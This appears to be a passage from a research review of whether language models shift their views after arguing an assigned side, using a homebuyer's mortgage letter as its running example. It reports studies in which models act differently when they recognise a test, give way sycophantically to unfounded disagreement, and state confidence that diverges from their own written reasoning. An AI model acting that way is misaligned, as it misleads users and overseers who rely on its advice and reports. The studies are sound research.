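
Lehr and colleagues base their argument that GPT-4o has a rough equivalent of a self on the extra shift it showed under free choice. They accept that a context effect could explain the whole result of their first study, but not this extra shift. Before the second study, they had predicted that choice would make no difference to a machine. The main theories of consistency in human psychology all refer to a person's sense of "I" or "my attitude", so they reason that a model that responds to choice must have something that plays the same part.

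The argument that a context effect would not depend on choice is weak, because the offer of a choice is itself text in the context. Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that its effect differs in kind from that of any other small change to a prompt. The original results give them some support, since free choice widened the shift much more after favourable essays (d = 0.98) than after hostile ones (d = 0.25). Lehr and colleagues attribute the difference to the free-choice wording, which also raised ratings of Putin a little in general and so partly hid its effect after hostile essays. But wording that raises his ratings whichever side the essay takes is the kind of stray influence Cummins and colleagues describe.

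Cummins and colleagues also reran the first Putin study three times. In half of the conversations the model wrote the essay, as before, and in the other half the user's message supplied it. They did this once in the chat interface and once through the API. The third time, they put the whole exchange into a single message, with labels attributing the essay to either the model or the user. GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay's slant in all three reruns.

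These reruns show that GPT-4o could shift without having written the essay. They can't show why choice mattered, because every conversation in the first study used the free-choice wording. The letter reports an effect under both kinds of authorship but doesn't test whether the two effects were equally large, so self-commitment could still have added to the shift. In Janis and King's study, for comparison, speakers shifted more than their listeners, but the listeners shifted too.

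In their reply, Lehr and colleagues cite new data to dispute the reruns by Cummins and colleagues. If a model's own essay does move its ratings more than a pasted one, self-commitment is part of the explanation, and the reruns understate its role. That still would not show that the model has a self, because a model can respond to a label marking text as its own the way it responds to any other label.

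A sharper test would vary only the request. Researchers could place the same essay in the model's turn after a free-choice request in some conversations and after an order in others, and word each request a dozen different ways. If choice still mattered across all the wordings, the effect would be unlikely to come from incidental features of one prompt.

The multi-laboratory replication also weakens the argument. Lehr and colleagues read sensitivity to choice as a sign of a humanlike self because they took it to be characteristic of people. But the thousands of students in the replication, who certainly have selves, showed no such sensitivity. This makes the effect of choice a poor test for a self, though it doesn't prove that the model lacks one.

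### Acting out a famous experiment

GPT-4o may also have been repeating a result it learned in training. Bose describes three ways a model could produce a classic human result. It might be open to the same kind of influence as people, recognise the experiment and behave as a subject is expected to, or reproduce memorised statistics.

To tell these apart, Bose ran five classic experiments, including Asch's, with and without naming them in the prompt. Bose also replaced the textbook content with invented content of the same structure. In the Asch experiment, for example, strings of made-up symbols replaced the lines whose lengths people compare. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B went along with the wrong majority in 39 percent of trials with the symbols, compared with 83 percent with the lines.

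Bose then added a sentence telling the models that they were warm, cooperative and valued group harmony. With this sentence and the name of the experiment in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46 percent of trials with the lines and 4 percent with the symbols, as one would expect if it was recalling a particular experiment. Switching from lines to symbols affected gpt-oss-120B much less, lowering its rate from 97 percent to 86 percent, so its conformity probably had a more general cause.

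When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it gave the correct answer in the transcript and then overrode it to follow the group, which suggests that it had not misjudged the lines. Bose warns against reading too much into such explanations, and notes that naming the experiment may work as an instruction to conform.

The other experiments followed different patterns. Framing, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss, appeared only with the label and grew stronger with invented content. The sunk-cost effect, in which people stick with a failing project because of what they have already spent, never appeared. Bose tested four of the five experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone, so the differences between experiments may be specific to that model.

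Models from the GPT-4o family can also behave differently when a test is recognisable. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* compared answers to health questionnaires with and without cues to what the questionnaires were. The GPT-4o models' answers shifted a lot on the mental health questionnaires, and hardly at all, or in the opposite direction, on one about drinking. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, showed the reverse pattern. Recognising a test can therefore affect the model that Lehr and colleagues tested, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

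In the Putin experiment, recall of the psychology literature explains the effect of choice better than it explains the shift as a whole. According to textbooks, people who are ordered to argue a side barely change their minds. A model repeating that account should have kept its ratings steady when the researchers insisted on an essay, but GPT-4o's ratings moved. They moved more under free choice, which matches the textbooks but not the behavior of students in 39 laboratories. GPT-4o might have learned what the literature says about people more thoroughly than how people behave. Differences in wording between the prompts would also explain the extra shift, and the published results can't separate these possibilities. Running the essay task on an invented politician, with and without a mention of induced compliance, would help.

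### Why the buyer need not wait for an answer

Cummins and Lehr disagree about what the Putin experiment reveals, but both teams found that GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the side it had argued in its essay. This shift is also the best-supported similarity to people, who move somewhat toward a side they have argued even when they were told to argue it. There is much weaker support for the claims that choice makes the shift distinctively human and that the shift suggests the model has a self.

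The homebuyer, who directly ordered the letter, doesn't need those claims. If the advice then leans toward the fixed rate, the buyer may take the wrong loan, and the harm is the same whether the model was imitating a dissonance experiment or continuing in the tone of the letter. Researchers can measure the lean without knowing which explanation is correct.

Researchers can still take better questions from the human experiments. Studies of models have mostly asked for opinions, which have no agreed right answer. Schwardmann and colleagues also asked debaters about facts, and the mock litigants had to put a figure on a claim. In the mortgage case, researchers could ask the model to calculate the charge for leaving the fixed-rate loan after two years, or to estimate the probability that the variable payments will rise by a fifth. If the answers differ depending on which letter the model has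 just written, neither taste nor the buyer's priorities can justify the difference.

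## Does a longer debate shift a model's beliefs, confidence and choices?

Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5's stated positions shifted substantially after debate, but this shift was not carryover. Each model in that experiment defended the view it already held, so every change of answer moved it away from the side it had argued. The homebuyer worries about the opposite, that the model will move toward the side it argued in the letter.

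Longer exchanges shift models' views and make models more confident of winning the debate. Nobody has yet shown how much of the shift in views comes from a model's own arguments.

### Ask, argue, ask again

Geng and colleagues asked each question twice, before and after a task that filled the model's context with text. They used four tasks:

- **Debate.** Two models from different families discussed how to answer a query. The prompt warned each that the other would start from an opposing view, and invited it to argue that its own view was correct.
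- **Persuasion.** Only one of the two models had the job of changing the other's mind. It used a set technique, such as supplying facts or encouraging empathy.
- **Reading.** The model read up to 80,000 words by a political author, such as Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* or John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, and summarised the parts that captured its spirit.
- **Research.** The model searched the web for material on the same works and wrote a report.

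For debate and persuasion, the researchers picked moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests on which the two models disagreed. One dilemma was whether a city should let street artists perform with loudspeakers while a backlog delays their permits. For reading and research, they used 51 political survey topics, such as gun control and rent control.

In the test of stated belief, the model chose between two opposing statements. In the test of action on the dilemmas, the model took a role, such as the city official, and said what it would decide. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then matched the decision to one of the two statements. On the political topics, the model had to complete a job with software tools, and its choices implied a view. In one job it staffed a border checkpoint and refused an applicant whose documents were missing. The judging model counted this as support for stricter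 immigration controls, which is a generous reading because a clerk who was only following the rules would also have refused.

The table shows how often the second answer or action differed from the first, in percent.

| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: action | Reading: stated | Reading: action | Research: stated | Research: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
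| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

Reading and research shifted models less than debate did. The choice of questions may be part of the reason, since a model is probably easier to shift on a dilemma that already divides two models than on a standard survey topic.

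The reading task resembles the buyer's letter more than the debate does, because by the end the context holds a long one-sided text and the model's own summary of it, with no opponent. The models' stated beliefs moved toward the book's politics. Grok 4 changed its answer on 51 percent of topics after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, but only 16 percent after Machiavelli's *The Prince*. Conservative works moved models further than progressive ones, probably because the models started out leaning progressive and had more room to move the other way.

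Removing the relevant passages did not reliably undo the shift. On ten topics, the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to the question. Grok 4 still changed its answer in about 90 percent of cases after conservative texts. It also changed its answer in 77 to 90 percent of cases when it read only the closest sentences, so either part of the text could shift its answers. If the mortgage letter works the same way, its general enthusiasm for certainty and peace of mind might still shift the model's advice after its claims about interest rates are deleted.

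### When stated views and actions come apart

Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in a quarter of the debate cases and its action in 40 percent. GPT-5 changed its stated position more often than its action. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a later summary of the work, Geng writes that a model can report no change in its position while choosing or allocating resources differently.

Some of this gap may come from how the researchers measured actions. The city official can allow the performance, make the artists scale it down or stop it, but the judging model, GPT-5-mini, has to assign the decision to one of two statements. In a sample answer, the model being tested allowed the show with noise limits, a fixed finishing time and escalating penalties, and GPT-5-mini classified this as support. It might have assigned a similar answer with slightly tougher conditions to the other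 statement.

Noise accounts for some of the changes too. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models as judges of questions such as whether a text was harmful or machine-written. Their verdicts changed in 2 to 9 percent of cases when the researchers repeated the question, added a meaningless string to the prompt or swapped the order of two arguments. A 40 percent change in actions after debate is far too large to be noise, but GPT-5's 9.9 percent change after research might be mostly noise.

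The distinction matters when a buyer wants the model to do something as well as give an opinion. A model asked "Should I take it?" might describe the choice as evenly balanced, yet fill the list with fixed-rate loans when asked to "shortlist three lenders for me."

### Persuading oneself or being persuaded

A debater reads its opponent's speeches as well as its own. Suppose a model's own speeches pull its rating toward the side it defends by S points, and the opponent's speeches pull the rating away by O points. If the two pulls simply add up, the debate shows only the difference:

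observed shift away from the starting side = O − S

On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points away from its starting side. Its opponent's speeches could have moved it 29.2 points while its own had no effect, or its opponent's could have moved it 44.2 points while its own moved it 15 points back. The average fits both explanations equally well. The buyer's letter has no opponent, so the buyer needs to know the effect of the model's own speeches, which can't be worked out from this debate. The percentages in the table are even less useful, because a model that became more convinced of its own side would pick the same statement again and count as unchanged.

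The persuasion task comes closest to separating the effect of a model's own speeches from the effect of its opponent's arguments. When only one side was assigned to persuade, GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 61 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the technique, compared with 55 percent after debate. Having a side to defend in the debate may have made it less likely to change. But Claude Sonnet 4 changed about as often as it did after debate, and DeepSeek V3.1 changed slightly less often. The persuaders also followed different instructions from the debaters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a model's own speeches.

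*Belief Engine* describes this as a general problem with debating agents, where it is often unclear from the transcript whether a stance moved because of evidence, anchoring, echoing or a drift in role. It proposes a separate program that records each argument and updates a numerical stance by an explicit rule, so that the record shows why the stance moved. One setting controls how much new evidence counts, and another controls how firmly the starting view holds. This is useful for building simulations, but it replaces the model's own way of updating, which is what the buyer is relying on.

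An experiment could measure the pulls directly with four copies of a model. The first would debate, the second would read the finished debate as an outsider, the third would write its speeches without receiving a reply, and the fourth would do an unrelated task. The third copy is in the position of the buyer's model.

### What extra rounds add

Geng and colleagues tested length in one-sided persuasion, not in debate. They used two persuasion techniques on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared conversations of 2 to 10 rounds. The models' stated beliefs changed in the early rounds and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing as the conversations got longer.

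Other studies of stated answers have also mostly found that the first attempt to change a model's answer has the largest effect. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models over three turns of persuasion and found that the first turn often changed the model's stance, while later turns had diminishing effects. In *Jagged Judges*, the researchers repeated one mild challenge for ten turns. About 80 percent of verdicts stayed the same, and almost all of those that changed did so in the first two turns.

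The result was different when another model read the conversation and wrote a new challenge each turn. About 80 percent of verdicts again survived the first turn, but the share kept falling, to around 50 percent by the tenth. Length seems to matter most when it brings new arguments. For the buyer, ten requests to polish the same letter may add little to any shift in the model's views, while ten requests to answer the spouse's latest objection could add a good deal. This is an extrapolation, since the challengers in these experiments attacked the model's verdict, and the buyer is asking the model to write.

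Models can also argue less as a conversation gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) scored long exchanges between models for traits such as agreement and rebuttal. Between the opening turns and turns 18 to 20, the agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 and the rebuttal score fell from 0.16 to 0.06. A long debate can therefore contain less advocacy than its length suggests, because the models may spend the later rounds agreeing. The hedging score also fell, from 0.39 to 0.10, so the late turns sounded more certain.

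### Both sides expect to win

A model's confidence that it will win a debate rises even when it keeps arguing an assigned side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran three-round debates among ten models on six policy motions, such as whether to cap one person's voting rights in a large social media company at 15 percent. The schedule assigned each model its side. After each speech, the model bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

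In some debates, a model faced a copy of itself and was told the copy was equally capable. In one version, the model was also told that its chance of winning was exactly 50 percent. In another, the models could see each other's bets. The last column gives the sum of the two sides' average closing bets, which should be 100.

| Debate | Bet after opening | Bet after rebuttal | Bet after closing | Two closing bets added |
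|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 166.5 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 150.4 |
| Copies, with the 50 percent chance stated | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 114.2 |
| Copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 148.3 |

Even if some motions favour one side, that can't explain why the two sides' confidence in winning adds up to more than 100 percent, because any advantage to one side lowers the other's chance by the same amount. In 61.7 percent of debates between different models, both sides finished with confidence above 75 percent.

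About half of the average rise from 50 to 57 came from two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which began well below 50 and ended above it. OpenAI's o3-mini bet exactly 50 at both the start and the end. Stating the odds restrained the models, but their average bet still rose.

Making the bets public changed very little. Public and private bets started within a point of each other and rose by about the same amount. But the prompt printed for the public version also includes the 50 percent statement, while the main text describes those odds as only implied, so it's unclear whether the models were given the statement. If they were, it restrained public bets far less than private ones.

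Prasad and Nguyen also had a model compare each bet with the private reasoning behind it. The bet and the reasoning matched in 86 percent of cases, whether the bets were private or public. Where the reasoning contained an explicit number, mismatches were slightly more common for public bets (20 percent) than for private ones (18 percent). They treat the mismatches as a worrying sign that written reasoning does not reflect a model's confidence, but most of the bets matched the reasoning.

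The bets have two limits as evidence about advice. First, a model can expect to win without believing the position it argues. Second, the timing favoured optimism, because each model bet after writing its latest speech but before seeing its opponent's reply. A well-calibrated debater would allow for the missing reply. The buyer's model never faces such a reply, which could make this optimism worse.

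A model may become more confident whether it keeps its answer or accepts its opponent's. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. Models that defended their answer did not lose confidence, and those that gave way often became more confident in the opponent's answer than they had been in their own. The debates also corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90 percent confidence. But a user can't tell from a rise in confidence whether a model has defended its answer, given way, or corrected a mistake.

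### Newer models

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), the most recent debate experiment, found much steadier answers. Qian had groups of two or three models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, discuss 50 opinion questions on political and social issues, and told them at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile, where hostile meant stress-testing the other's position.

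The instruction had a large effect on what the models said about each other's arguments. They reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of friendly replies, depending on the group, and in 10 to 19 percent of hostile ones. The instruction had little effect on their own answers. Qian found that a model's first and last answers were the same in 92 to 97 percent of cases. This is the best evidence so far that a current model can argue as instructed without changing its mind.

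For two of the models, Qian could also measure how strongly they endorsed the text of their earlier position after either a peer's counterargument or neutral filler of the same length. The earlier debate had no such filler control. Endorsement was lower after the counterargument. Qwen's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while the other model, Inkling, hardly changed its rating. This softening would not have shown up in a choice between fixed options, but it might in prose advice.

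Several things could explain why these models held steady when GPT-5 had not. Qian did not select questions to make the models disagree. The tone instruction could change from one turn to the next, so the arguments did not stay on one side for long. Each model's original answer also remained in the conversation, which may have kept its position from shifting. The buyer's conversation contains a letter but no earlier recommendation from the model.

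Models' positions look less stable in conversations with a user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had a judging model classify each reply in 289 five-turn conversations with simulated users, and the verdict stayed the same throughout in only 31.5 percent of the conversations. The models gave way to the user at once in debates but resisted at first under direct questioning. Because the simulated users were pressing an opinion, these results can't show what a model's own arguments contribute.

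### Advice after a long one-sided exchange

None of these experiments ended with the kind of request for advice that the buyer might make after an hour of drafting the letter and rebutting each of the spouse's objections. The closest match is the city official's decision, because the model had to weigh a described situation and answer in its own words. Those decisions changed in 18 to 41 percent of cases after debate, though an opponent was arguing against the model.

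The buyer has reason to be wary if the model now calls the fixed rate "clearly" the better choice, because that certainty may have built up over the drafts without any new fact about the buyer's finances. Prasad and Nguyen found that models' confidence rose less, by 3 points from 67 to 70, when a prompt asked them to consider why the opponent might win. This suggests that some of the excess confidence comes from attending to one side, though the models' bets were still well above 50.

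A strong letter also isn't a sign of what the model would have recommended. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) recorded four models' views before they argued, and a judging model generally rated their arguments against those views as clearer, more relevant and better supported than their arguments for them.

Asking the model whether the drafting has changed its mind is a weak check because it tests only the model's stated view. In the persuasion experiments, stated views settled early, while decisions kept changing. A buyer who then asks for a shortlist of lenders or a completed application would learn more from which loans the model picked and which it left out.

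## How firmly does a model hold to an earlier answer it can still see?

Models hold firmly to an earlier answer that they can see, but often drop it too readily when someone disagrees. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a model changed its answer in 13.1 percent of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5 percent when it was not. The homebuyer's model can see its letter when it gives advice, so it might likewise stick to the position it argued there. But the model in the experiment first chose the option it rated more likely to be correct, whereas the buyer told the model which side to argue.

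### The same question with the first answer shown or hidden

Most of the tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Each question offered two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. After Gemma chose one, the researchers sent it a second prompt containing the earlier exchange. They either left Gemma's answer in place or replaced it with "xx".

The second prompt also included advice from another model and gave that model's accuracy, from 50 percent (chance) to 100 percent. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The researchers made up the other model, which let them set its answers and accuracy. They told Gemma it could change its answer and asked for a final choice. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in every combination of these conditions.

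The table shows the percentage of final choices that differed from the first. The figure for a hidden first answer without advice is calculated from the others.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12 | 0 |
| Agrees with the first answer | near 0 | 0 |
| Contradicts the first answer | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Average | 32.5 | 13.1 |

The row without advice isolates the effect of seeing the earlier answer. Gemma switched about one time in eight when that answer was hidden, which is the noise baseline, and never when it was visible.

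The researchers also measured Gemma's confidence, using the scores that a model gives to each possible next word. They rescaled these scores so that, for example, answers given with 80 percent confidence were right about 80 percent of the time. Without advice, Gemma's average confidence in its first answer hardly moved when the answer was hidden, but rose by about 21 percentage points when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, in which seeing one's own earlier answer raises confidence in it. They compare it to an experiment in which people judged the general direction in which a field of dots was moving, then estimated the exact direction. The estimates leaned toward people's first judgments.

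Larger models showed the bias too. Averaged over the kinds of advice, hiding the first answer raised the switching rate by 16.7 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and 15.3 in GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, switched in 42.6 percent of cases when its answer was hidden and in 18.1 percent when it was shown.

### Whether copying explains the bias

A model might repeat an earlier answer simply because it appears in the text, without considering the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question it always got right. In some trials they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8 percent of the time, so it was not simply copying the earlier answer.

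Still, the model kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, on a question it could easily check. Some of those cases may be due to the advice, since the figures average over all three kinds. A model can't check a mortgage recommendation in the same way, so it has less to correct itself with.

Another possible explanation is that models rely more on text in the context than on facts recalled from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the earlier answer and the facts were in the context. Gemma switched answers in 17.2 percent of cases when its earlier answer was visible and 33.2 percent when it was hidden, almost as large a gap as before. But the bias disappeared when the researchers credited the visible answer to another model, which suggests that Gemma held to the earlier answer because it was its own.

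The bias also appears on questions that aren't about latitude. The researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on four-option trivia questions, using its initial confidence, the advice and whether its first answer was visible. The same statistical model predicted Gemma's behavior on maths problems fairly closely. However, both sets of questions had correct answers and fixed options. The prompt also pointed to the earlier answer and invited Gemma to reconsider it, which a buyer who just asks "should I take it?" doesn't do.

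### Too much weight on disagreement

In the same experiment, when the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma lost far more confidence than the evidence justified, which looks like the opposite fault.

Bayes' rule gives the right amount. Suppose a model is 80 percent confident in option B, and a source that is right 70 percent of the time picks A. The probability that B is correct becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63

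Confidence should therefore fall by 17 points, and the model should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, advice against that answer lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows. In this example, confidence would fall about 43 points, to 37 percent, and the model would switch. Advice that agreed with the first answer moved Gemma's confidence by only 1.1 times the correct amount.

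Gemma even gave weight to advice that carried no information. Under Bayes' rule, a source that is right half the time on a two-option question should not change confidence. But when such a source contradicted an earlier answer that was hidden from Gemma, the model switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77 percent.

Training may have encouraged this, because developers train chat models partly on human ratings, which can reward a model for giving way. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain the results, because a model that simply deferred to others would also overweight advice that agreed with it, and because the model was less likely to change its answer when it could see it.

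Even when Gemma could see its earlier answer, contrary advice moved its confidence twice as far as it should have, once the researchers subtracted the boost in confidence that comes from seeing the answer. The boost and the overreaction have opposite effects, so Gemma's final confidence in these cases was close to correct on average.

GPT-4o, the model that wrote the Putin essays, was more extreme. Without advice, it changed its answer in 0.7 percent of cases when that answer was visible and 35.2 percent when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted its answer, it switched in more than 80 percent of cases, whether or not the answer was visible.

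A model can therefore be both stubborn and easily swayed in the same conversation, depending on whether anyone disagrees with it. If the buyer accepts the letter and asks for advice, the model faces no objection to what it wrote. But if the buyer mentions that a brother-in-law prefers variable rates, the model might change its advice more than that opinion warrants. Such a change would not show that the model had set the letter aside and weighed the loans properly.

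### Measuring persistence with a Markov chain

Kumaran and colleagues gave models one chance to change a single answer. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured persistence over 20-turn conversations. The researchers asked models a series of questions, each similar in meaning to the one before, and labelled each reply by whether it showed a particular behavior. They studied refusals, wrong answers to trivia questions, and sycophantic replies.

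They treated the labels as a Markov chain, a model of a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. Here the two states are refusing and complying. The measure adds two probabilities:

persistence = P(refuse, after a refusal) + P(comply, after complying)

If earlier replies made no difference, the model would refuse with some probability p whatever it had just done, and comply with probability 1 − p. The probability of refusing after a refusal and the probability of complying after complying would then add up to exactly 1. A sum above 1 means that replies tend to resemble the one before.

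On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse, the two probabilities averaged 0.90 and 0.67 across three open models, which gives 1.57. A model that had just refused therefore refused again with probability 0.90, and one that had just complied refused with probability 0.33. The gap between these is 0.57. Two turns on, the probabilities of refusing are

- after an initial refusal: 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.33 = 0.84
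- after initial compliance: 0.33 × 0.90 + 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.52

After two turns, the gap is 0.32 (0.57 × 0.57). Each further turn multiplies it by 0.57, so after five turns the first reply makes a difference of only about 0.06. The real decline is probably somewhat slower, because Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back had a small influence of their own.

Persistence was much weaker for the other behaviors, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones were unrelated. The table's last column comes from a separate test on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers kept the question the same and varied the preceding reply.

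| Behavior | Similar questions in a row | Unrelated questions in a row | Same question, different previous reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy toward a hesitant user who is right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy toward a confident user who is wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Wrong answer (Natural Questions) | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
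| Wrong answer (TriviaQA) | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Two closed models gave similar results on the four sets the researchers tried. The sums ranged from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5, and both models had their highest sum with the hesitant users. The researchers left out refusals for these models because the companies' filters would have interfered.

### How much of the persistence comes from history

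A high sum doesn't prove that earlier replies influence later ones, because similar questions may be alike in difficulty. In an invented example, half of the topics are dangerous and half are harmless. A model refuses 95 percent of requests about the dangerous topics and 5 percent of requests about the harmless ones, and it answers each request with no memory of the others. When consecutive questions share a topic, another refusal follows a refusal 90.5 percent of the time, because the first refusal is a strong sign that the topic is dangerous. Compliance follows compliance equally often, so the sum is 1.81 even though earlier replies have no effect on later ones.

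Shuffling the questions brought the real sums close to 1, but it would also bring the sum in the invented example down to 1. The drop therefore can't show whether models pay less attention to their earlier replies when the subject changes, as Simhi and colleagues suggest, or whether the shuffle separated questions of similar difficulty.

The test with a fixed question is better evidence. Llama's sum for refusals on SORRY-Bench was 1.17, meaning that it was 17 percentage points more likely to refuse the same request after refusing than after complying. The gap in the main experiment was much larger, at 57 points. The comparison is rough, because the larger figure averages three models and the smaller one comes from one model on a reduced set of questions. It still suggests that shared difficulty accounts for much of the persistence and history for some of it.

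Even the 17 points may not come from the model's own reply. A refusal usually follows an alarming request, which also stays in the conversation and might itself make the model more cautious. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation. They also found that persistence was stronger where the model's internal activations for the two states were further apart, but this correlation doesn't establish the cause either.

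The weaker result is the useful one for the buyer. The advice question comes right after the letter and is about the same mortgage, and Simhi and colleagues saw the most persistence under those conditions. But repeating a type of behavior, such as refusing, is different from repeating an opinion.

### Early attempts that spoil later ones

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found a more practical problem with early answers. They split complete instructions for tasks such as coding and maths into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

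Across 15 models, scores were an average of 39 percent lower when the instruction was given in pieces over several messages than when it was given all at once. Listing the pieces in a single message caused almost no loss, so their wording didn't explain the drop. The two reasoning models in the group did no better than the others.

Models often answered before they had the facts, and then built on that answer. In the coding and maths tasks, the average final score was 30.9 out of 100 when a model made its first full attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. The researchers did not control when a model made its attempt, so easier problems or better judgment may explain part of this gap, but all 15 models scored higher with the latest attempts than with the earliest.

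Another test comes closer to showing that the earlier conversation lowers scores. At the end of some conversations, the simulated user restated everything in one message. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 without this restatement, 76.6 with it, and 90.9 when it received the same information in a new conversation. Since the final message contained all the necessary facts in both of the last two cases, the 14-point difference between them most likely comes from the earlier text, including GPT-4o's own failed attempts.

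In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed the model's replies from similar maths conversations but kept the user's messages, and accuracy partly recovered. They then used a judging model to check GPT-5.2's replies in 150 real conversations for anything wrongly carried over from an earlier reply. It flagged 104 of 729 replies, about 14 percent.

The most common fault was following the content or form of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. When asked to reflect on some code, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, wrote another version of the code. The buyer faces a similar risk at the third message, where a model asked for a neutral explanation might write a milder version of the letter.

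Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, such as Wikipedia passages, and reran the flagged cases from the three most common categories. None of the 96 was faulty this time, so the length of the conversation was not the cause. Some would probably have been fault-free on any second run, because the researchers had selected them for being faulty, but it is unlikely that all 96 would have been.

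Models may hold to earlier text even when it is poor. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), a judging model graded how closely each reply followed the reasoning of the reply before it, and the grades were about the same whether that reasoning was sound or misleading. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), models finding their way through a maze likewise imitated the earlier moves in their context even when those moves were poor. Gemma did better, correcting most of the planted errors about even numbers, but those errors were unusually easy to spot.

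Models also have trouble finding their earlier mistakes. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, had Llama 3.1 8B play a guessing game with yes-or-no questions, and after a wrong guess asked it which of its earlier inferences was wrong. When a separate program calculated the most likely error instead, reaching the right answer took 41 percent fewer further exchanges than when the model made its own diagnosis. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misreading may distort the model's search for the error.

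### Answers that move without new evidence

Models also abandon answers when given no new information about the question. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked multiple-choice questions and then repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine turns. On maths problems, "Think again" lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 40.7 percent to 30.1 percent at its lowest point, and "You are wrong" lowered that of GPT-4.1-nano from 31.5 to 19.1 percent. Answers also drifted on a set of opinion questions, where the researchers counted any departure from the first answer as a change.

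Simply repeating the question to Gemini nine times moved its accuracy by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. A hint of doubt had a large effect, which fits the oversensitivity to disagreement in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

He and colleagues also modelled the changes as a Markov chain, with correct and incorrect answers as the two states. If a model turns correct answers into incorrect ones with probability a, and incorrect answers into correct ones with probability b, its accuracy settles in the long run at

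b ÷ (a + b)

With invented values of 0.10 for a and 0.05 for b, accuracy would end up at 33 percent, even if it started at 80. The same formula helps explain why GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by about two points on a very hard exam where it began at 10 percent, since a model that starts below chance can gain by switching at random.

He and colleagues tested older and mostly small models, and GPT-4o lost much less accuracy than the others. Their results still suggest that a buyer can't rely on asking "Are you sure?" to find out whether the letter biased the model's advice. If the model then drops the fixed rate, the question itself may have caused the change, whether or not the letter had biased the advice. If the model sticks to its advice, it may be doing so because it can see its earlier answer.

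### From a sincere answer to an assigned letter

In all of these experiments, the models first gave sincere answers, good or bad. None was told to argue for a particular option, so the results don't show whether a model would hold as firmly to an option it was assigned.

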